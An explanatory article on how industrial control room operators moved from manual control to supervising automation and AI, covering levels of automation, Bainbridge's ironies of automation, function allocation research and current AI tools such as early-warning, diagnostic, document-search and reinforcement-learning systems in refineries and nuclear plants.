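# Plant operators and AI: trust, workload and the move from manual control to supervision

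## What a control room operator does

A control room operator monitors and controls an industrial plant from a central console. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water treatment plants employ operators, usually in shifts around the clock because the processes rarely stop. Operators cannot see inside the pipes, so they follow the process through measurements, and for most of a shift automatic equipment makes the adjustments. They once set valves by hand, but many now oversee automation that diagnoses faults, recommends actions or changes the plant's settings. Some of that automation uses artificial intelligence (AI). How well this arrangement works depends on psychology as well as engineering, because operators have to trust the automation about as much as it deserves and be able to run the plant when it fails.

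### The layers of plant control

A power station boiler shows how the layers of control fit together. Water flows into a steel vessel called the drum, where steam separates from it and flows to the turbine. If the water level in the drum falls too far, the boiler's tubes overheat, and if it rises too far, water gets into the steam line and can wreck the turbine. A sensor measures the level, and a valve on the feedwater line controls how much water enters. Sensors, valves, pumps and fans make up the bottom layer of control, and a large refinery can have several thousand connections between such devices and its computers.

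The next step is the automatic control loop, in which the operator enters a setpoint, the value the level should hold. A controller then repeatedly compares the measured level with the setpoint and moves the valve to reduce the difference, or error, without needing a person. The usual type, the PID controller, combines the size of the current error, the error that has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing.

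A distributed control system is the computer network that runs all of a plant's control loops and feeds the operators' screens. It is called "distributed" because it splits the work among many controllers, often close to the equipment. Each handles part of the plant, so a failed controller disables only that part.

Many plants later add advanced process control on top, to save fuel or raise output. A single loop deals with one measurement, but a change in one part of a boiler affects others. More fuel, for example, raises the steam pressure and also disturbs the drum level. Model predictive control, the best-known technique, uses a mathematical model of these effects. At each step, the program calculates a series of moves that should bring the plant closest to its targets over a future period without breaking any limit. It carries out only the first move, then takes new measurements and calculates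 again. The moves are typically new setpoints for the loops below. Process plants have used the technique since the 1980s.

Alarms alert the operator when the control loops have not kept a measurement in its proper range. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before the situation gets worse. Alarm systems often fall short of this, and a big upset can set off more alarms than anyone can read.

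If the drum level keeps falling after the alarm, a trip in the safety shutdown system cuts off the fuel, whatever the control system or the operator is doing. Interlocks block dangerous actions, such as lighting a burner before the fans have cleared the furnace of unburnt gas. HSE's *Control systems* calls for enough independence between protection and control that a common cause does not disable both. Where the two share power supplies, wiring routes or even maintenance staff, the designers have to explain how they achieve that independence. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an article from a company that makes such equipment, places the shutdown system after the alarm and the operator, followed by relief valves, dikes to contain a spill, and then the emergency services.

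The operator is one of the plant's protective layers, and safety engineers estimate how often that layer will fail. HSE gives one in ten as the typical assumption for how often an operator will fail to take the correct action when it is needed, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred. These are planning assumptions and are of little use for judging a particular operator. A company that claims a failure rate below one in ten must treat the alarm system and the operator together as a safety system, and show that the combination is reliable enough.

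### A shift and an upset

*Conduct of Operations for Control Room Personnel* (2013), a guideline for fossil-fuelled power stations from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), divides a shift's work among several roles. The unit operator runs the main console and is responsible for all the equipment it controls. The control room supervisor, whom many plants call the shift supervisor, directs the crew and normally stays off the controls to keep the whole plant in view. Assistant unit operators work in the plant itself, among the machinery. Refineries divide the work in much the same way but use different job titles. O*NET OnLine's *Petroleum Pump System Operators, Refinery Operators, and Gaugers*, an American occupational listing, includes both "board operator" and "outside operator". "Field operator" is the common general term for the person outside.

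The unit operator's shift starts with a handover. The incoming operator reads the previous shift's logs and inspection sheets and hears which equipment is out of service and what work is coming up. The handover is also a chance to notice if someone has arrived too tired to work. Refineries depend on the same paperwork. *Effective Shift Handover* (Plocher, Yin and colleagues) describes shift logs as the way control room and field operators are supposed to coordinate across shifts.

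The operator then spends hours mostly watching the screens and panels, checking the important ones more often, for the first sign of a drift. When the grid needs more power, the operator raises a setpoint and watches the plant respond. Outside, the field operator walks a round and listens, touches and smells, because a small leak in a boiler casing may not show on any sensor. Maintenance crews warn the control room before they set off an alarm, so that the operator expects it. When an alarm is unexpected, the operator informs the supervisor, looks up the written response and finds the source. EPRI wants operators to assume that every alarm is real until they have shown otherwise. Equipment that can run automatically normally stays in automatic, except during special tests and repairs. The operator records changes and events in the log, which has legal standing and may become evidence after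 an accident.

Suppose a pump feeding the boiler begins to fail. The level controller opens its valve further to make up for the weaker flow, so at first the level on the screen hardly moves. An operator who also checks the valve's position may notice the problem at this point. Otherwise, the first clear sign is the low-level alarm, which sounds once the valve is fully open and can no longer compensate.

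At that point the operator has to work out why the level is low. A failing pump, a burst tube and a faulty sensor can look similar on the screen, but each calls for a different response. The operator starts the standby pump, reduces the boiler's load and sends the field operator to look at the suspect machine. The supervisor keeps visitors and phone calls away. When there is no time to ask, EPRI expects operators to act on their own judgement and tell the supervisor as soon as they can. If no procedure fits, they should try to limit injuries, protect the public and limit damage to the plant and the environment. If the level still keeps falling, the shutdown system trips the boiler. The operator then confirms that the fuel is off, and the crew begins to look for the cause.

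### From hand-set valves to screens

Operators in early process plants worked at panels beside the equipment. This took a lot of people, and none of them could see the whole process. Engineers then brought the measurements together in a central control room, where dials, chart recorders and individual controllers covered the walls and operators walked up and down to read them. Computers arrived slowly after Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, got the first industrial control computer in 1959. Honeywell and Yokogawa each introduced a distributed control system in 1975, and from then on screens replaced the wall instruments, though not everywhere or completely. In 2013 EPRI was still advising power stations to balance screen monitoring with attention to the meters and charts on the main board.

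Centralisation let companies run plants with fewer people. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) presents a method for judging crew sizes, developed after HSE noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. The regulator worried that a smaller crew might cope with normal running but lose control of an emergency.

Operators who work away from the machinery also have less information about it. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), point out in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that nuclear operators developed their expertise by handling analogue controls and noticing things like vibration and sound. They expect operators of new reactor designs to take few manual actions in routine running and to depend entirely on displays to detect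 trouble. Most process plants had already moved partway in this direction before anyone installed AI, since control loops held the plant steady and operators stepped in for the exceptions.

### Supervisory control

Engineers named this kind of work "supervisory control" decades ago. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (edited by Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) is the report of a US National Research Council workshop on the subject. In supervisory control, strictly defined, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through sensors and actuators. The name comes from a comparison with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how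 capable the staff are.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions:

- **Plan**: decide what the computer should control and when to shut down.
- **Instruct**: program those plans into the computer.
- **Monitor**: watch the automatic operation and adjust setpoints while it continues.
- **Intervene**: break into the automatic loop to stop a task, deal with an emergency or allow a repair.
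- **Learn**: draw from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

A boiler operator plans when preparing for a rise in demand, instructs when entering the new setpoint, and intervenes when starting the standby pump. Operators monitor and make small adjustments in a fast cycle. Moving from an intervention back to new instructions takes longer, and what operators learn may take a long time to affect the plans. Sheridan and Hennessy describe this work as intermittent and mostly mental, whereas manual control was continuous and physical.

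They also saw that a supervisor cannot follow everything that happens in a complex plant, and might not be able to weigh it all even with every fact available. The supervisor therefore depends on the computer to select what matters and present it clearly. Automation also left awkward cases to people. In the nuclear plants of the time, automatic safeguards dealt with extreme events, but operators had to take the follow-up actions and handled the less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

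Sheridan and Hennessy noted that the computer between the person and the plant might mainly carry out commands, mainly interpret data and give advice, or do both. AI systems can be divided the same way. An AI adviser detects, diagnoses or recommends, and leaves the action to the operator. With the failing pump, it might flag that the feedwater valve is opening but the flow is not rising, and suggest checking the pump. An AI controller changes plant settings itself, within limits that people set. It might start the standby pump and lower the load before any alarm sounds.

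The same software can often either advise the operator or control the plant, depending on whether its output goes to a screen or into the control system. The difference matters to operators because they can reject bad advice before it affects the plant, but may not notice a bad control action until after it has. Researchers have defined finer levels of automation between the two, but the basic distinction is whether a person or the software takes the action.

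### Trust, workload and simulated plants

Two terms from psychology, trust and reliance, describe how operators deal with such systems. Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help in an uncertain situation. It depends on how trustworthy the system seems, as Sheridan and Hennessy stress, so an operator may distrust a sound system and waste time checking its work. Reliance is the act of following the automation, leaving it in charge or not checking it. An operator with too much to do may rely on a system without trusting it much.

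Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and memory. An operator sitting still and puzzling over a fault may have a higher mental workload than one busy turning valves. Situation awareness means knowing the plant's state, what that state means and how it will change. EPRI defines it as how accurately a person understands the actual conditions at a given time.

Researchers cannot cause faults in a working refinery to see how its crew reacts, so much of the research on these subjects takes place in simulated plants. A microworld is a simplified plant simulated on a computer, and its users are often students. Idaho National Laboratory developed the Rancor Microworld, which runs on a desktop workstation and gives the participant a simplified control interface for several reactor units. A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole control room and runs it from a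 model of the entire plant, so a professional crew can work together much as it would on shift. Some research facilities reproduce the room more flexibly. The NRC's Glass Panel Simulator in Chattanooga, which Morrow and Hughes Green describe, has touchscreen consoles arranged in a full-scale control room layout.

The choice between small laboratory tasks and large simulations affects how much a result can prove. Small tasks are cheap and easy to control, but they may leave out the conditions that cause trouble in a plant, so their results may not carry over. Large simulations are closer to the real job, but they are expensive and participants need a lot of training. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted researchers to use both and to check the results against real plants. They also considered experienced participants essential, a requirement that a microworld experiment with students does not meet.

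## How work is divided between operator and machine

American nuclear guidance, quoted in *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), defines function allocation as assigning responsibility for a function to personnel, to automation or to a combination of them. In a plant, this decision determines what operators do during a shift, which skills they practise and what they face when the machine fails.

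### Fitts's list

The best-known guide to function allocation comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. Its 11 statements compare the abilities of people and machines. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

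Designers who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Controlling a boiler's water level would go to the machine, because the work is fast and repetitive. The operator would still work out why a feedwater pump is failing.

de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a simple and mostly accurate description of what engineers do. Computers usually gather the data and run the routine control, while operators diagnose, plan and decide. But an accurate description of common practice does not show that the practice is good.

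The Fitts list has also aged. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries about its 11 statements. The respondents thought machines had overtaken people at detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured opinion rather than performance, and it predates most of the recent progress in AI.

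A deeper objection is that anyone who can describe a task precisely enough to compare a person with a machine can probably build a machine to do it. People would then keep only the tasks that nobody can describe. In 1962 Fitts recognised this problem and called the effort to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The 1951 report warned against using its list carelessly, but engineers remembered the list much better than the warnings. De Winter and Dodou point out that the report urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over if it broke down. It also predicted that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and said that human jobs should be active.

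### Levels and stages

Fitts's list treats each task as belonging to a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where operator and computer often worked on the same task. They described ten levels of automation. In the version that later researchers usually quote, the computer:

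1. gives no help, so the person decides and does everything;
2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to;
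10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Up to level 4, the computer at most advises the operator. At level 5, called management by consent, it acts only after the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it. A distracted operator who does nothing will therefore delay a good action at level 5 but let a bad one proceed at level 6.

From level 7 upwards, the computer decides and acts, so the levels differ mostly in how much the operator finds out. The scale therefore combines authority and information, which a designer could choose separately. A plant could give software full authority and still show the operator everything it does.

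A single number for a system's level of automation also hides differences within the system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. An AI adviser that collects hundreds of readings and diagnoses a fault has a high level of automation in the first two stages and none in the last. A safety shutdown system has a high level in all four.

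Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They want designers to judge a proposed system first by its effects on the operator, including mental workload, situation awareness, manual skill and the risk that the operator will stop checking the automation, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Their model organises these questions, but experiments on failures and takeovers are needed to show whether a higher level of automation makes operators perform worse.

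### One fault at five levels

The nuclear industry uses a shorter, five-level scale, which Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) set out in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*. It runs from manual operation through shared operation, operation by consent and operation by exception to autonomous operation. The same levels can describe a chemical plant.

Suppose a chemical reactor should run at 80 °C, but the temperature reading has crept up to 82 °C. The reaction gives off heat, and cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries it away. A warmer reaction runs faster and gives off more heat, so a small rise can turn into a runaway that the cooling cannot stop. The higher reading might be due to a weak cooling pump, deposits on the jacket wall or too strong a feed. The sensor might also be reading high, in which case extra cooling would be a mistake because it would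 slow the reaction and let unreacted material build up, which could later react all at once.

The work might divide as follows:

| Level | Who notices | Who diagnoses | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Shared | Control loop; operator, if watching | Operator | Control loop for the cooling; operator for the rest | Control loop and operator |
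| Consent | Software | Software; operator checks | Operator, on the software's proposal | Software, once approved |
| Exception | Software | Software | Software; operator for critical decisions | Software, unless stopped |
| Autonomous | Software | Software | Software | Software; operator as backup |

In manual operation, the operator sees the temperature in a vessel rising, compares it with the coolant flow and the feed, and opens the cooling valve. This requires knowing how the whole process behaves, including how long the vessel takes to respond. Acting by hand also helps the operator diagnose faults. For example, if opening the valve hardly changes the coolant flow, the pump is the most likely cause.

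In shared operation, an automatic loop opens the valve as soon as the temperature rises. As with the boiler's drum level, the operator has to watch the valve as well as the reading. This requires knowing where the valve normally sits, how much further it can open, and how to put the loop in manual and control the temperature by hand.

Under consent, the software detects that the valve is unusually far open for the current feed, diagnoses deposits blocking heat transfer, proposes cutting the feed by a tenth, and waits for the operator's approval. To evaluate the proposal rather than just approve it, the operator needs to know which readings led to the diagnosis, what else could explain them, and how long the decision can wait. If the diagnosis is based on a faulty sensor, the operator has to catch the mistake.

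Under management by exception, the software cuts the feed and reports that it has done so. The operator must also know what it will do next, how to stop it, and what state the plant would be in if it stopped halfway. *Automation*, a chapter of a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2003), likewise requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output. On the nuclear scale, operators must also approve critical decisions at this level, which might include dumping the reactor's contents. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 has no such rule, so an operator cannot tell from the phrase "management by exception" which decisions will still need approval.

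In autonomous operation, the system handles the whole event. On the nuclear scale, operators normally cannot disable such a system, although they may be able to start it by hand. They monitor it and act as backup where necessary, feasible and permitted. For the reactor, the operator must be able to tell whether the feed valve really closed and whether the temperature is falling. The operator must also know what to do if either has not happened, which may occur once in a career.

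The operator does less physical work at each level of automation, but someone who may have to take over still needs to understand the reactor, and now the software too.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied process operators.

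Bainbridge's argument begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which follows almost from logic alone because no other tasks remain. Bainbridge also claims that these tasks are an arbitrary collection with little support. That claim is empirical, since a careful design team could avoid this outcome.

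One task left to the operator is taking over when the automation cannot control the process. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator may need to take unusual actions and use more skill than normal. But automation has also removed the everyday control work that used to maintain this skill.

Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. The studies show the value of experience, but they compared different groups of people, so they cannot show whether, or how quickly, an expert's skill fades without practice. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

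Diagnosis also depends on recent involvement. People who control a process by hand have a mental picture of its current state and what it is about to do. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that picture. An operator who has only been monitoring may have to make the first decisions of an emergency without such a picture.

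The other leftover task is monitoring the automation. Bainbridge relies on laboratory research on vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators log the readings is a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour figure may not apply exactly to a control room, where operators move between several displays, phone calls and other jobs.

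If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster and more accurately than a person, then no operator can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, so Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task". This applies less to the computer's results than to its reasoning, because an operator who cannot redo the calculations behind model predictive control can still see whether the reactor is at 80 °C. However, a steady reading can hide a fault, as in the boiler example, so Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should also watch for unusual changes in the process and should fail in obvious ways.

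These steps lead to the paper's best-known irony. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need operators to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge cites a study in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator, and she does not conclude that plants should return to manual control. She recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping the process is simple and inexpensive. For processes that cannot just stop, she suggests that operators take manual control for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if managers dismiss that idea. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, she says the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

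*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists who study operators tend to see variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. In the reactor example, the operator who doubts the sensor and sends someone to check departs from the routine, but may be the only protection against a wrong diagnosis.

### The NRC staff review

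The NRC examines how the designers of a new reactor divide work between people and machines. Its guidance on this still rests mainly on research it published in 1983. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, all NRC staff, looked for anything better in the literature since then. They screened 8,729 sources by title, then narrowed them down by abstract and full text to 123.

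One objection to person-versus-machine lists is that some AI systems now match or beat people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. When either could do a job, knowing which is better at it does little to determine which should do it, and the right choice may depend on circumstances such as how busy the operator is. Operators and machines also share many tasks. For example, a computerised procedure can collect and evaluate the readings for a step while the operator oversees the result.

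New reactors add safety functions that neither a person nor a computer performs. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets water leak from the reactor's cooling circuit into the steam side. The reactor will probably shut down automatically, but if the automation fails, the operator shuts it down. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator, and software could take over some of those steps. Natural circulation moves cooling water past the fuel without anyone controlling it, so it doesn't fit in a list that assigns each function to either people or machines. Operators still have to know whether it is working, because a valve that maintenance workers left closed could stop it.

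*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* reviews 123 sources, of which 111 discuss how to keep people involved. All 111 recommend an allocation that can change with conditions over a fixed one, and most recommend that the operator control the change. The paper also reports overwhelming support for moderate automation, meaning management by consent or by exception. These figures count recommendations, so they show how far researchers agree but provide little evidence of how much safer a plant would be. The search also had a gap, because the team set aside any keyword that returned more than 1,000 results to keep the work manageable. The team tried to fill this gap by following up reference lists, which produced 44 of the 123 sources.

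The review concludes that designers can still begin as Fitts did, with the strengths and limits of people and machines. It also finds that almost every paper on keeping people involved reserves decisions for them, much as Fitts did. In slides presenting the review in 2026, Dickerson answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether allocation methods need to change.

The slides also include a decision chart for engineers. If safety requires full automation but they cannot achieve it, they are to automate every function they can. The operator is left with the remaining functions, which is the arrangement Bainbridge criticised.

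### How the operator's tasks change

Operators in a supervisory role spend less time moving valves, holding measurements steady, doing routine calculations and copying down readings. They also have fewer ordinary deviations to spot themselves, since alarms and software catch most of them. As automation increases, they carry out fewer of the steps in familiar procedures.

Operators spend more of the shift monitoring. They also spend a larger share of their effort on setting the automation's targets and limits and on dealing with unfamiliar faults, because the automation handles the familiar ones. Checks with field operators matter more when the screen shows a software diagnosis that someone needs to confirm at the equipment.

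Supervising automation gives operators tasks that hardly existed under manual control. They keep track of what the automation is doing and in which mode, judge its recommendations, and approve or veto its actions. They must notice when it is working from bad data. They also decide when to switch it off, take over from it, and later hand control back with the plant in a state the automation can manage.

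These new tasks can add more work than automation removes. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Automation can also shift mistakes from manual control to setup, since people who get poor feedback make errors in setting up automatic equipment too. Dickerson also points to the work of communicating with the machine and the danger that operators who distrust it will take manual control at a bad moment.

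Operators may resist moving to supervision because they lose the skill that gives them status and the confidence that they can take over. Without that skill, the work is boring but carries great responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

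## What AI systems now do in control rooms

Most of the AI now in control rooms advises operators, while a few systems change plant settings themselves. The companies that supply these systems have published figures on warning times and energy use, but almost nothing on how well operators perform when using them.

The systems fall into four kinds, though a single product may combine several. The failing feedwater pump from the boiler example shows what each would do:

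| Kind | Input | Processing | Output | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Live measurements | Compares recent trends with those that preceded past upsets | A forecast that the drum level will reach its alarm in 12 minutes | Check the trend and decide whether to act early |
| Diagnosis with recommended actions | Live measurements, plus a model of the plant or records of past faults | Looks for the fault that best explains the readings | The pump as the likeliest cause, and advice to start the standby | Test the diagnosis, then act |
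| Language-model assistant | A question in ordinary words, plus procedures and reports | Finds relevant passages and writes an answer from them | The procedure for losing a pump, with its source | Check the source and apply it |
| AI controller | Live measurements, targets and limits | Picks the move it has learned will work best | A new valve position or setpoint | Set the limits, monitor and take over if needed |

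### Early warning

An early-warning system estimates whether a measurement is about to cross its alarm limit, whereas an ordinary alarm sounds when the limit is crossed. Engineers usually build an early-warning system by marking when each upset began in old plant records, then training a model to recognise the pattern of readings in the minutes before.

If the steam pressure is 4 bar above its limit and falling by 0.2 bar a minute, it will reach the limit in 20 minutes. If the fall also speeds up by 0.02 bar a minute every minute, it will take only about 12. A trained model learns from past upsets how much weight to give the distance from the limit, the speed and the acceleration, rather than following this formula.

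TotalEnergies has tried this at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter oils and solid coke. The unit depends on a steam-driven compressor. If steam pressure dips, the compressor can trip, which shuts down the unit and sends gas to the flare. With enough warning, operators can cut steam to less important equipment first.

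The software, Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, predicted five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, according to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). Honeywell (2025) gave the same figures but called the results preliminary. In a June 2026 talk, Thomas Klein, who works on process control at the refinery, reported predictions 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before. He credited part of the improvement to new inputs, such as how fast the pressure was changing and how close it was to the threshold, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). Operators had acted on at least two of the alerts.

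Those two alerts are the closest thing to evidence from Port Arthur on operator outcomes. They show that operators were willing to use the tool, but nobody has published a comparison with operators who worked without it. The published accounts also omit how many dips the model missed and how often it gave a false warning. Accuracy can't replace those numbers, because if dips occur in 1% of hours, a model that never gives a warning is right 99% of the time. Klein's figure is also hard to interpret, because an accuracy that "increased by 85%" might have risen to 85% or by 85% of its earlier value.

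The refinery tried two other predictions. One model forecast when the coke drums, which fill and empty in turn over about a day, would be ready to switch. It reached 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it because switching also depended on conditions the model did not cover. The other forecast when coke in the heater tubes would need blasting out with steam, which happens every 28 to 30 days. It was also about 75% accurate, and Klein saw strong potential in it. The same accuracy can evidently be enough for one decision and not for another, since an error of a few hours may do little harm in planning a monthly job but could make a forecast useless for a daily one.

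### Diagnosis with recommended actions

Diagnostic software looks for the cause that a warning leaves out, such as why the drum level will fall. It either compares the plant with a model of how it should behave or searches for similar events in the plant's past.

PRO-AID, a tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, takes the first approach. It uses a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the plant and calculates what each reading should be. A mismatch between the calculated and actual readings indicates a fault, and the pattern of mismatches helps identify it. If a flow meter after a pump reads low and the pressure there is low too, the pump is a likely cause. If the meter reads low but every other reading is normal, the meter itself is probably wrong. PRO-AID gives a probability for each possible fault.

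Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how Argonne's engineers then added a language model to explain PRO-AID's diagnosis. A symbolic engine between the two turns PRO-AID's reasoning into a structured record and restricts the language model to what the record contains. Operators can also ask the language model questions about the system and its sensors. This should stop the language model from inventing a fault, but if PRO-AID's diagnosis is wrong, the operator will still get a clear explanation of it.

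The engineers tested the combination at a facility for testing sodium-cooled reactor components, where it identified a faulty sensor and explained the problem to the operators. They concluded that the system can be trusted in complex settings, but one fault is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The test also did not establish whether the explanation helps operators make better decisions. Argonne intends the tool for both new and older plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Government-funded AI tool developed to help monitor and manage nuclear reactors*.

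The alarm guidance at Port Arthur takes the second approach. Honeywell's software combines past alarms, the responses to them and the plant's piping diagrams into advice on what happened before and what worked. The AI models do this work offline, and TotalEnergies' own experts checked and approved the guidance before operators received it. A fault with no precedent may have no useful entry. The guidance covers more than 300 of the coker's tags, the labelled measurements and devices in the control system. In June 2026 it was available to the unit's operators and still under evaluation. Klein judged it most valuable for new operators and those working their way up to the console, but gave no figures for how quickly or accurately they responded.

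Electricity grids have similar tools. The grid company TenneT has deployed GridOptions in its control room to help operators deal with congestion, when lines would otherwise have to carry more power than they safely can. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster's *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* criticises such tools for offering only one-way assistance. The software provides context and recommendations, but the operator cannot work with it to refine them, for instance by ruling out an option and explaining why. The paper proposes interface designs for that kind of exchange, but it is a design study and does not show whether GridOptions has improved operators' decisions.

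### Language-model assistants

Nuclear plants have so far used language models mostly to find documents. A plant's procedures, licence conditions, maintenance records and reports of past incidents can run to millions of pages, and a keyword search will miss a report that describes the same problem in different words.

The usual technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software divides the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. A question about a "feed pump losing suction" can therefore turn up a report about "cavitation", even though the two share no words. A language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages. The answer can still be wrong if the search finds an outdated procedure or the model misreads a passage,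 so the user needs to check the source.

In November 2024, Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, announced the first on-site installation of generative AI at a US nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) describes it as a tool to help workers navigate technical reports and regulations. The plant's owner hoped it would cut searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

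In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with three industry organisations, including EPRI. One part answers questions from guidance and technical reports, and another searches the industry's records of past events. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the search models were trained on more than 53 million pages from the NRC. Plants tried the assistant for six months before the launch. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA combines the search models with private industry material, such as operating records. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check.

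Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations during 2026, and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Most plants have adopted AI to help with documents, not to run the reactors. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, does not expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

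A planned third part of NIVA would draft troubleshooting plans for faulty equipment, which is closer to the operator's own work. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), EPRI's slides for an NRC symposium, scheduled this module for the second quarter of 2026. At the August launch it was still in development, with a trial due later in the year. The launch announcements described what staff could search but gave no measurements of staff speed, errors or workload.

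Language models could also follow the plant's live state. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a "workroom" in which several AI agents support a nuclear crew. One tracks alarms, another looks up procedures, and another challenges claims that lack evidence. They can read plant data but cannot operate anything.

Hildebrandt, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, focuses mostly on how this could go wrong. Each agent works from a snapshot taken when the software calls on it. If the agent starts writing at 10:14 and a pump trips at 10:15, its answer at 10:16 may still rely on the pump. Two agents may also be working from different information without anyone noticing. Hildebrandt therefore wants timestamps on the data, warnings on stale answers, and a rule that an agent must check the current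 readings before reporting that a procedure applies. The paper is a design argument and includes no trial to show how much these measures would help.

### AI controllers

The best-documented AI controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results.

For the chemical reactor that should run at 80 °C, a simple reward at each step would be:

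reward = −(temperature − 80)² − w × (valve movement)²

The first term is zero at the setpoint and becomes more negative as the temperature moves away in either direction. It is −1 at 81 °C, −4 at 82 °C and −16 at 84 °C, so it penalizes large errors heavily. The second term penalizes big valve movements, which can wear out the valve and make the process swing. The engineers choose the weight *w*.

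The controller is trained to maximize total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting a little less than immediate ones. Because cooling takes several minutes to work, opening the valve wide might bring the temperature down quickly but then take it to 77 °C, which scores −9. That later score counts toward the total, so the controller learns to open the valve less, or to start closing it before the temperature reaches 80 °C.

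A reinforcement-learning controller usually learns in a simulator, because its first attempts are close to random. Over many runs, it learns to estimate how much future reward each move tends to bring in each situation. Model predictive control produces a forecast that operators can see, but a reinforcement-learning controller may have no forecast to display.

The choice of reward also affects what the operator sees. If engineers add a penalty for using steam, the controller may let a measurement sit slightly off its setpoint because correcting it would use too much steam. An operator who doesn't know about the penalty may mistake this for a fault.

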